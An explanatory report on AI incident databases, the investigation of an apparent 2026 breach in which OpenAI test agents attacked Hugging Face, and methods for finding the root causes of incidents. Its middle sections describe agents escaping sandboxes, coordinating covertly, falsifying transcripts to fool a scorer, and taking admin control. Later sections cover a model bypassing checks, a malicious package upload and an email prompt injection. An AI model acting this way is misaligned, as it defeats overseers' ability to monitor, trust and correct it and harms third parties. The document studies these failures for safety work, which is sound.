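In general, the number of incidents on record is *N* × *n* × *d*, where *N* is the number of incidents, *n* is the share the developer notices and *d* is the share of those it discloses. The public sees only the product of these three numbers. B would have six records if it had 300 incidents and poor monitoring, but also if it had six incidents and reported them all.

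If B adopted A's monitoring and disclosure without becoming safer, its record would rise from 6 incidents to 90. Anyone who used the database to rank developers would penalize B for its better monitoring and disclosure, which gives developers a reason not to look hard for incidents. Similarly, OpenAI's long list of incidents partly reflects the search it carried out after the Hugging Face attack.

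Real developers' models aren't used equally either. If A's models did ten times as much work as B's, A's rate of incidents per task would be one thirtieth of B's. To calculate a rate, a researcher needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks agents carried out or the hours they ran, and no public database has these figures for each developer. The OECD does report that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits.

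Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases both miss. If one database had 200 incidents, another had 150, and 50 appeared in both, the standard estimate of the total would be 200 × 150 / 50, or 600. The method assumes that an incident's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. AI incident databases draw on the same news, so their overlap would be larger than the method assumes and the estimate would be too low. The estimate would also leave out incidents that had no chance of reaching the press.

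### A million confidential reports

In the United States, pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and others can report safety problems confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. Many of the reports concern near misses, which often leave no damage for anyone else to find. NASA is not the aviation regulator, and it removes identifying details before it shares a report. Pilots have good reason to report mistakes such as drifting from an assigned altitude, because the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

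Turri and Dzombak put the total at over a million reports and call the system a prime example of how confidentiality can encourage participation. They suggest that anonymous reporting of AI incidents could also bring in more first-hand accounts. These would include incidents that currently go undisclosed or get no press coverage.

But even a million reports cannot show how often near misses happen. People choose whether to report, so nobody knows how many events are missing, and the share that goes unreported may differ between airlines, airports and jobs. Two crew members may report the same event. The waiver of penalties may also encourage people to report punishable mistakes more than other hazards. If reports about one runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or a safety campaign may have reminded pilots to report. Richards and colleagues note that such data typically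 reflect reporting behaviour more than the number of events.

Analysts can calculate a death rate for aviation because fatal crashes are hard to hide and passenger miles are known. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. For AI agents, outsiders usually don't know how many incidents occur or how much the agents are used. In controlled tests, the number of runs is known, such as UK AISI's 122, but the conditions are artificial.

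A confidential system for AI would also need different protections than the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers. Pilots can lose their licences, and the regulator that issues them can promise leniency. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear dismissal, which a regulator's leniency would not prevent. Removing names also might not hide who wrote a report, because there are so few leading developers.

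### What the databases are good for

A single well-documented entry can show that a kind of harm is possible. Before replacing a telephone helpline with a chatbot, a charity could search the AI Incident Database and find a report of a chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. It could then test its own chatbot for this failure without knowing how common the failure is.

The databases can also alert people to new kinds of harm. Booth reports that since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Changing press interest may explain part of that shift, but the shift is large enough to justify looking for better evidence, such as police or bank records. Mylius is working with the AI Incident Database and others to interpret its reports using ideas from disease surveillance.

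Researchers can use the entries to study how institutions react, as Richards and colleagues did, or to find cases for closer study. Richards and colleagues give the example of Carl Macrae, who identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving vehicle. He could do this because regulators had published investigation reports, which most entries in the database lack.

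The OECD plans to expand its monitor to include court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and direct submissions. Court rulings could add sworn evidence to cases that news reports describe only briefly, and direct submissions could include incidents that journalists never covered.

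## What did an independent investigation add to the account of the Hugging Face breach?

Few AI incidents get a proper investigation report. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face has reports from the victim, the developer and three outside investigators, so readers can compare what each could find out. The outside investigators changed the public account of how many agents took part and what their goals were.

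### The breach

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with the filters that normally block dangerous hacking switched off. It intended to keep each agent cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

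Some agents began leaving one another messages on an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used it to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran code on 41 server instances, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

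OpenAI learned of its own role in the breach almost by accident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led it to files that the agents had stored on an outside account, which included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

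### The first accounts

Hugging Face published the earliest account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name a developer. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) adds that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM, a model that anyone can download.

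On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". OpenAI did not say in the post how many agents were involved and sometimes referred to "the model" in the singular, so a reader could easily have assumed there were only one or two. A week later, OpenAI added that the more capable model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that its agents had used four accounts on other companies' services during the attack.

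OpenAI dated these additions. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of reporting, because a dated correction records what an organisation knew at each point. Without the dates, readers could not tell an honest early mistake from an account the organisation had quietly changed.

Hugging Face published a longer post-mortem in late July. An employee who helped write it said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. This was consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but it added little independent evidence about motive, because Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning and OpenAI had contributed to the post-mortem.

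OpenAI gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, which Willison (2026) used to compile a chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The company disclosed that agents had been writing to one another on an improvised message board, and that they had used such boards during training since May. The breach, which had first looked like a model going too far, now looked like a large group of agents working together.

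### What the investigators found

On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

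The investigators also gave a different explanation of the motive. Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use did not allow a break-in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found one another in the process. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

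The agents could then have submitted their flags and stopped, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check their transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Over the following days, most of the agents' work on the board went into projects to fool this scorer. One project led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

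As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The flags would have passed, so the agents' break-in at another company to get around the check was unnecessary.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compares the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it. Her account of the motive calls for a different response from a developer, because better protection for the answers would address theft but do little about agents that set out to deceive whatever is checking their work.

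Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the others. Some ran experiments to get results useful to the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances on the test. The investigators also searched for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

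OpenAI had the same transcripts, but its own report from the same day gives a different account of the motive.

### Where the August reports disagree

OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation for its technical report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

| Question | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
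| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to their tasks |
| Did agents falsify records of their actions? | Yes, in small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts | No attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see |
| What happened before 7 July? | A brief account, based on one transcript from 26 June | Message boards and escapes to the internet from May onwards |
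| What happened after 13 July? | Outside the agreed scope | Agents gained deeper control of OpenAI's own systems |

The investigators have the stronger case on the agents' motive, because they traced messages back to the agents that wrote them and read the reasoning around them. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI also mentions attempts to trick the test's evaluator, but treats the attack itself as a search for answers.

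Both explanations may be true of different agents or different days. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents were already asking one another on 8 July for test material hosted on Hugging Face, before most of the work on the scorer. The files they took do not show which explanation applies, because private benchmark data could help both an agent looking for answers and one studying the scorer.

The disagreement about falsified records is harder to explain. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. They say these changes appear in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may be referring to different logs, or may not count small tests. A company that relies on such records to monitor its agents needs to know which explanation is right, but outsiders do not have the data to tell.

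The most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct come from its own technical report. According to the report, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity took the service down, and staff found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs over the next two days and then resumed the tests.

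Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and handling incidents. That may be true, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check this claim, so readers have only the company's word for it.

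Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also omits the prompt that the agents received. Wijk and colleagues do not reproduce it either, but they report that it clearly told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This rules out the explanation that nobody had told the agents what was off limits.

### How three people investigated 1,200 agents

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who Wijk and colleagues say was working under contract to METR. On 29 July, they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

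- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the benchmark itself contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark. The others resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI raised the speed at which the team could run those models tenfold over the visits. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data.

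The copy of the message board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split to fit. After reassembling the fragments, the team had around 6,000 files, 63,000 separate messages, and a few thousand other items it could not classify. The transcripts contained the agents' raw chains of thought, and many were millions of tokens long.

### Why the choice of transcripts mattered

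The investigators' understanding depended heavily on how OpenAI selected the transcripts.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | The same | The set held only a minority of the attack activity |
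| 15–16 August | 1,196 more, some of which overlapped | Any contact with the main message board | The set held nearly all of the board's activity |

Searching for signs of intrusion is a sensible way to find out how a break-in worked, but a poor way to learn what a group of agents was doing, because it favours agents that took part in the attack over those that planned, recruited or studied the scorer. OpenAI had picked the set of 285 transcripts for signs of the attack, so if the team had used them to estimate what share of agents joined it, the estimate would probably have been too high.

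To estimate how much was missing, the team checked the transcripts against the message board. On the second visit, it drew 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the author of only three in its transcripts. With such a small sample, that result is consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 45% by the Wilson method. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and found the author of 25% of them. After allowing for authors that the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

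The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI replied that this would take substantial extra time, and chose to go ahead with the existing transcripts as long as the report described the gap. The draft the investigators submitted on 7 August therefore stated that their transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later, OpenAI sent its own estimate and invited them back to work on a fuller set. OpenAI had good scientific reasons to do so, but the prospect of publishing a report with that statement in it may also have influenced its decision.

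For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple text search for the location of the message board, so it did not have to judge which agents mattered. The combined total was about 1,300 transcripts. The team drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts exhaustively for the source of each.

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that produced the message | 93 |
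| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because the 95% confidence interval for a result of 99 out of 100 runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%. Many transcripts have gaps or stop early, so the team estimates it has a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

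This check cannot find agents that never used the board. The team knows that some agents communicated elsewhere, including through Hugging Face datasets, though its searches suggest this was a small part of the total.

The fuller set changed what the investigators understood as well as how sure they were. During the first two visits, they had taken the word "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the board, for a stage in a larger project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work on fooling the scorer and had sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. They also discovered the falsified records only on this visit. A report based on the original two days would have left out the main organiser and the most worrying behaviour.

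### Weak points in the evidence

The falsified records make the transcripts less trustworthy. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, such as replacing a command's real output with the word "SPOOFTEST". In the cases they saw, agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and they did not mention humans. The 7% figure is probably too low, because the search missed some cases the investigators knew about. More skilful falsification might leave no trace. The investigators think it unlikely that this happened, because they would have expected to see attempts of middling skill along the way, and they saw none.

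The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the systems that held the board. By then, an agent could have deleted or altered messages. The team found that agents had tried this earlier and failed, but it had no transcripts from 19 July.

Three people could not read this much material, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent under study had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless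 description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios that the team does not believe the model deceived them, but that they have no way to confirm this. The team checked what it could by hand, but did not have time to read much of the output from three of the 12 automated searches it ran over the full set, including the search for agents that evaded security checks.

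The counts of agents and messages are fairly safe from these problems because the team could check them against the board. The explanations of why particular agents acted as they did deserve more caution because an AI agent often chose and summarised the examples.

The investigators could not run the research prototype, the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach, a reasonable precaution, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The transcripts show what the agents did in one situation, but without the model, the investigators could not change the instructions or remove the impossible tasks to see whether it would still misbehave.

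The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, which paraphrases or omits the rest. Outside researchers therefore cannot read most of the original wording to judge whether the paraphrases are fair, which matters in a study of motive. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the prototype.

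The agreed scope left out more than the redactions did. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how OpenAI ran its own investigation, or whether its planned remedies were adequate.

The team's outside members could not look into one event that fell just outside those dates. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI released in September, although OpenAI says the two models' later training differed. The episode suggests that the problem was not confined to one unusual prototype.

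### Was it independent?

Critics objected to the word "independent" in the report's title. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to the questions, selected the data, supplied the computing power and redacted the text. It could also decline to invite METR or Redwood next time. Some argued that no other industry would call this arrangement independent. Others thought the investigators should have withdrawn, or at least protested, when they learned that the behaviour had begun before the period they were allowed to study.

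METR says in its report that it worries about deterring developers from calling in outsiders, but it stands by its claims and conclusions. It also credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing extra data when asked, and hopes other developers will do the same.

If the investigators had withdrawn, the public explanation of the attack would still be that some models went looking for test answers, and the falsified records might never have come out. The investigators contradicted OpenAI on motive and on the integrity of its records, which they would hardly have done if the company had dictated their conclusions. They also published a detailed history of what data they requested and when they received it, so readers can judge the investigation's limits.

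But the critics are right that the investigation's scope was too narrow. The findings OpenAI would least have wanted to publish were about its models, such as the finding that agents knew they were breaking the rules. The terms kept the investigators from examining decisions made by OpenAI's staff, so they could not ask why the people on call on 27 June let the test continue.

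## How can an investigation tell a systemic cause from a local failure?

The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June may have made one bad judgement, or they may have followed a routine that would have led most people in their position to do the same. If the routine was at fault, retraining them would do little good. Researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and industry have worked for decades on how to tell these two cases apart, and the new methods for AI borrow heavily from their work.

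### Failures and controls

The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the work, such as a pilot, a surgeon or an engineer on call. A latent condition is a weakness that already existed, such as a flawed design or a bad management decision. *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* places active failures at the "sharp end" of a system and latent ones at the "blunt end", which includes managers, regulators and governments.

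Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *It is time to talk about people* quotes his premise that "humans are fallible and errors are to be expected, even in the best organizations". An investigator who accepts this will ask why no other defence caught the error.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that an investigator's choice of theory affects the findings. The domino model of the 1930s describes an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person who made the mistake. Investigators who use that model will tend to conclude that a worker was careless.

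Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. In her method, the investigator first states a limit that the system should have stayed within, such as "agents under test never reach the internet". The investigator then lists everyone and everything that should have enforced the limit, from software and operators up to directors and regulators. For each of them, the investigator asks what they should have done, what they did, what information they had, and why their action made sense to them at the time. Under this theory, an accident can happen even if every part works as designed, because the parts together may still fail to enforce the limit.

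Leveson and colleagues applied the method to Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water killed seven people in 2000 and made about 2,300 ill. The town's operators had not chlorinated the water properly and had falsified records. The province had also stopped testing towns' water in its own laboratories and did not require the private laboratories that took over to tell health officials about bad results, a gap that would have remained even if the operators had been fired.

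### How the NTSB assigns causes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, usually states a probable cause and then lists contributing factors, so its conclusions cover several levels of causes. In 2019 it reported on the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving vehicle, which Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona. The probable cause was that the safety driver failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors included that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, overseen its drivers weakly, and taken no measures against the complacency that automation encourages. The Board attributed these failings to a poor safety culture at the company. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests as contributing factors.

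A "contributing" factor can be important. The probable cause in this case is the event closest to the crash, while Uber's failings explain why a different driver might have done the same thing. Someone who read only the probable cause would blame the driver alone.

The Board can reach these higher levels because of its legal position. It is independent of the Department of Transportation, so it can criticise the regulator. It can subpoena records and witnesses, take custody of wreckage and test it. Manufacturers and operators contribute technical staff, but the Board runs the investigation and writes the conclusions. Litigants cannot use those conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording. The Board makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone or order changes. The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed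 to it within 90 days.

No American agency has this role for AI. According to Common Dreams, the federal body that Arnold and Llerena propose would have similar powers and could work with outside experts such as METR. Evidence in AI cases is easier to lose than an aircraft's wreckage, because a developer can delete logs on a schedule or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with its research prototype.

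### Which records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this tradition to AI. It draws partly on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to sort causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. The paper's own framework sorts causes into three groups.

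| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects a model to its tools | Users' feedback rewards flattering answers over correct ones |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A web page contains hidden instructions for the agent |
| Cognitive errors | Faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent overlooks an error message |

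System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the most immediate cause of the incident. "Cognitive" here describes faults in an agent's visible behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

One incident can have causes in all three groups. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. The public information showed that the software had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need logs, the model's reasoning and records of changes to the software.

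Because such records are often sensitive, the paper separates what a developer should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators.

| Record | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, including reasoning |
| System documents | The exact version, public documents and non-sensitive settings | Training data and methods, test results, and a log of changes to each version |
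| Tools | What each tool is and what it allowed the agent to do | What the agent did with it, how it got access, and the tool's state before and after |

Retention periods matter because developers can take months to find an incident. In 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach up to 54 days after the event, so it might have lost the evidence if it had kept records of its internal runs for only 30 days. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

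Their list does not include staff messages or records of managers' decisions. An investigator with everything on the list could find that training rewarded a behaviour, but might not learn that an employee had warned about it. This gap is significant because two of the four aviation levels concern supervisors and the organisation.

### METR's questions for investigators

METR set out its own questions in July 2026, in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The questions fall under three broad subjects:

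- The scope and character of the misbehaviour. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should also ask whether agents deceived people, colluded, or would have done something worse in other circumstances.
- Its origin in training. Investigators should ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether it emerged suddenly.
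- The remedy. Investigators should ask whether the developer's planned changes would reliably address the root causes.

Outsiders would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data to answer these questions. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The July investigation at OpenAI was a narrower one. Anthropic has since agreed to a broader METR investigation of its own incidents. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows employees to share confidential information.

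Outsiders can also test a remedy by attacking it. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer that responds to an escape by promising better monitoring should expect this kind of check.

### Testing a suspected cause

An alarming act by a model often has several plausible explanations, so investigators look for evidence that would distinguish between them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about such investigations, separates misalignment, where a model knew it was violating the user's intent, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realising. The distinction affects the fix, because a simple filter that blocks destructive commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model that meant to get around its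 developers could also get around the filter.

In the experiment the post describes, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic code check to a software library and then submit its work, but errors already in the library blocked the submission. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. The researchers concluded that it was avoiding work, because it did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix. It also never advised someone else to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. The researchers gave it chances to hide what it had done and found no sign that it took them, though they caution that it may have recognised the test.

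Reproducing the behaviour shows whether an incident was a fluke. One of Anthropic's research models broke into outside systems but stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns. The original transcript alone would have made the model look more careful than it was.

Investigators can also change one detail and rerun the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of reruns from one point, up from 11%, but went outside its test environment about as often as before. When told outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the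 package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns if it came right before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Clearer instructions at the start of a long task might therefore do little to prevent this behavior.

These reruns are imperfect because they began partway through a transcript in which the model was already misbehaving, and another Claude model simulated the responses of outside systems. They were still more informative than the model's own explanation. In July, Anthropic had described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

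**Searching the training data** can reveal whether a model learned the behaviour there. Besides finding examples, the investigator needs to know whether the behaviour scored better than the alternatives and became more common, because a model also tries many things in training that are not rewarded. Anthropic found cases in its reinforcement learning records where models misread evidence in a way that favoured continuing. The rate did not rise during training, so Anthropic inferred that its training environments did not directly encourage the habit. It found no definitive root cause. The habit could have come from an earlier stage of training, which a flat rate later on would not rule out.

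Searching other records can indicate whether an incident was isolated. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out. It found no further cases of similar severity. That is fairly strong evidence about the records searched, but the search could have missed a case if either the filter or Claude failed to recognize it.

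**Retraining without the suspect data** is the most direct test of a cause in training. METR says such experiments are helpful for the deepest investigations. If the behaviour disappears when everything else is kept the same, the data were necessary to produce it in that model. If the behaviour remains, the data may be irrelevant, or something else in the training may be enough to produce it without them.

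Causes can also combine. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. To test two suspect changes fully, a developer needs four versions of the model: one with neither change, one with each, and one with both. Testing ten changes would require 1,024 versions. Retraining a leading model even once is expensive, so investigators will usually have to use smaller models or repeat only a late stage of training, and the behaviour may not appear in those tests.

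In a related test in the other direction, Anthropic added more alignment training, and the biased reasoning decreased. This is good evidence that such training is a remedy, but it does not establish that a lack of it caused the incidents.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer tests an agent on a hacking exercise in an environment that should have no internet access, but one network rule is set to "allow" instead of "block". The agent finds the opening, connects to another company's server and copies a file. An engineer corrects the rule the next morning. Many incident reports could end with that fix, but an investigator can ask at each level whether the cause lies at a higher one.

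| Level | Evidence for a higher cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The setting | The wrong rule came from a template that many environments share | Someone typed it by hand, and all the other environments are sealed |
| The agent | It leaves through other kinds of opening too, despite clear instructions | It leaves only when the instructions are ambiguous |
| Training | Leaving earned higher scores, and a model retrained without those tasks stays inside | Leaving earned nothing extra, and the retrained model still leaves |
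| Staff and managers | Staff had reported similar escapes, and managers delayed repairs to meet a release date | Nobody had seen an escape before, or managers acted promptly on the reports |
| The industry | Several developers had the same fault for the same reason | Other developers with the same contractor and pressures had checked their networks and sealed them |

The investigator first checks the setting's history and finds that 36 of the developer's 400 environments use the same faulty template. One engineer's mistake cannot explain why nobody noticed the fault in the other 35.

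Next, the investigator runs the agent in 100 copies of the environment, and the agent leaves the environment in 60. When the investigator seals the network but keeps a stolen password within reach, the agent leaves in 55. So correcting the template would close one exit without changing what the agent does when it finds another. When the investigator gives the agent an exercise it can solve honestly, it leaves in 4 of 100 runs. This suggests that the cause is impossible tasks and whatever the agent learned to do when given them.

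The training records contain 1,000 attempts at impossible tasks. The agent left its environment in 40 of these and got full marks in 30, or 75%. It stayed inside in the other 960 and got full marks in 96, or 10%, because of errors in the scoring, so training rewarded leaving. A version retrained without the impossible tasks leaves in 12 of 100 runs instead of 60, so those tasks explain most but not all of the behaviour.

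The investigator then finds that an engineer had reported the impossible tasks two months earlier and that a manager had put off the repair until after a release. The delay could still be one manager's mistake. If release dates caused it, other safety repairs should also have waited longer just before a release. Average waits of 50 days before releases and 10 days at other times would support that explanation, while an average of 30 days in both periods would count heavily against it.

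To identify an industry-level cause, an investigator has to look at other companies. For example, in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the testing contractor Irregular says that one incident involved several of its customers and calls for a discussion of standards for internet access during tests. A shared contractor could explain why several developers had the same fault, but not why none of them checked the connection themselves, which might have a different cause at each company.

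Some arithmetic helps to compare the levels. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 tests a year, 1% of them have an opening, the agent uses an opening 60% of the time, and staff stop half of its attempts. The expected number of escapes is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30

If the original environment accounts for 10 of the 100 tests with an opening, correcting only that environment reduces the expected number of tests in which the agent uses an opening to 27. Changing the agent's training so that it uses an opening 6% of the time reduces that number to 3.

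The calculation treats the chances as independent, but a systemic cause can make them rise together. If a release deadline leads staff to skip network checks and ignore alerts, the share of tests with an opening might double to 2% and the share of attempts that nobody stops might rise from 50% to 90%, which would bring the expected number of escapes to 108. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in the model as opening and closing at random. A deadline can open several at once, and an investigator who studies each defence separately may not notice.

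### Hindsight, stopping points and vague causes

Once people know an outcome, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in the 1970s. An alert that preceded a break-in looks like an obvious warning afterwards, so an investigator may blame the staff who ignored it.

The investigator can reduce hindsight bias by counting similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. If staff received 200 such alerts that quarter and 199 were harmless, ignoring the other one was understandable, and it is more useful to ask why the system produced so many false alarms. The investigator can also show the alert to engineers who do not know the outcome and ask what they would have done. Neither method removes the bias completely, because the investigator still chose that alert knowing what came next.

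The point where an investigation stops is also partly arbitrary, because the facts of the incident don't determine which stopping point is right. An investigator can trace the wrong setting to a template, the template to a hurried team, the hurry to a release date, and the date to a race with competitors. A developer may prefer to stop at its contractor, while a critic of the industry may want to go all the way back to the competition.

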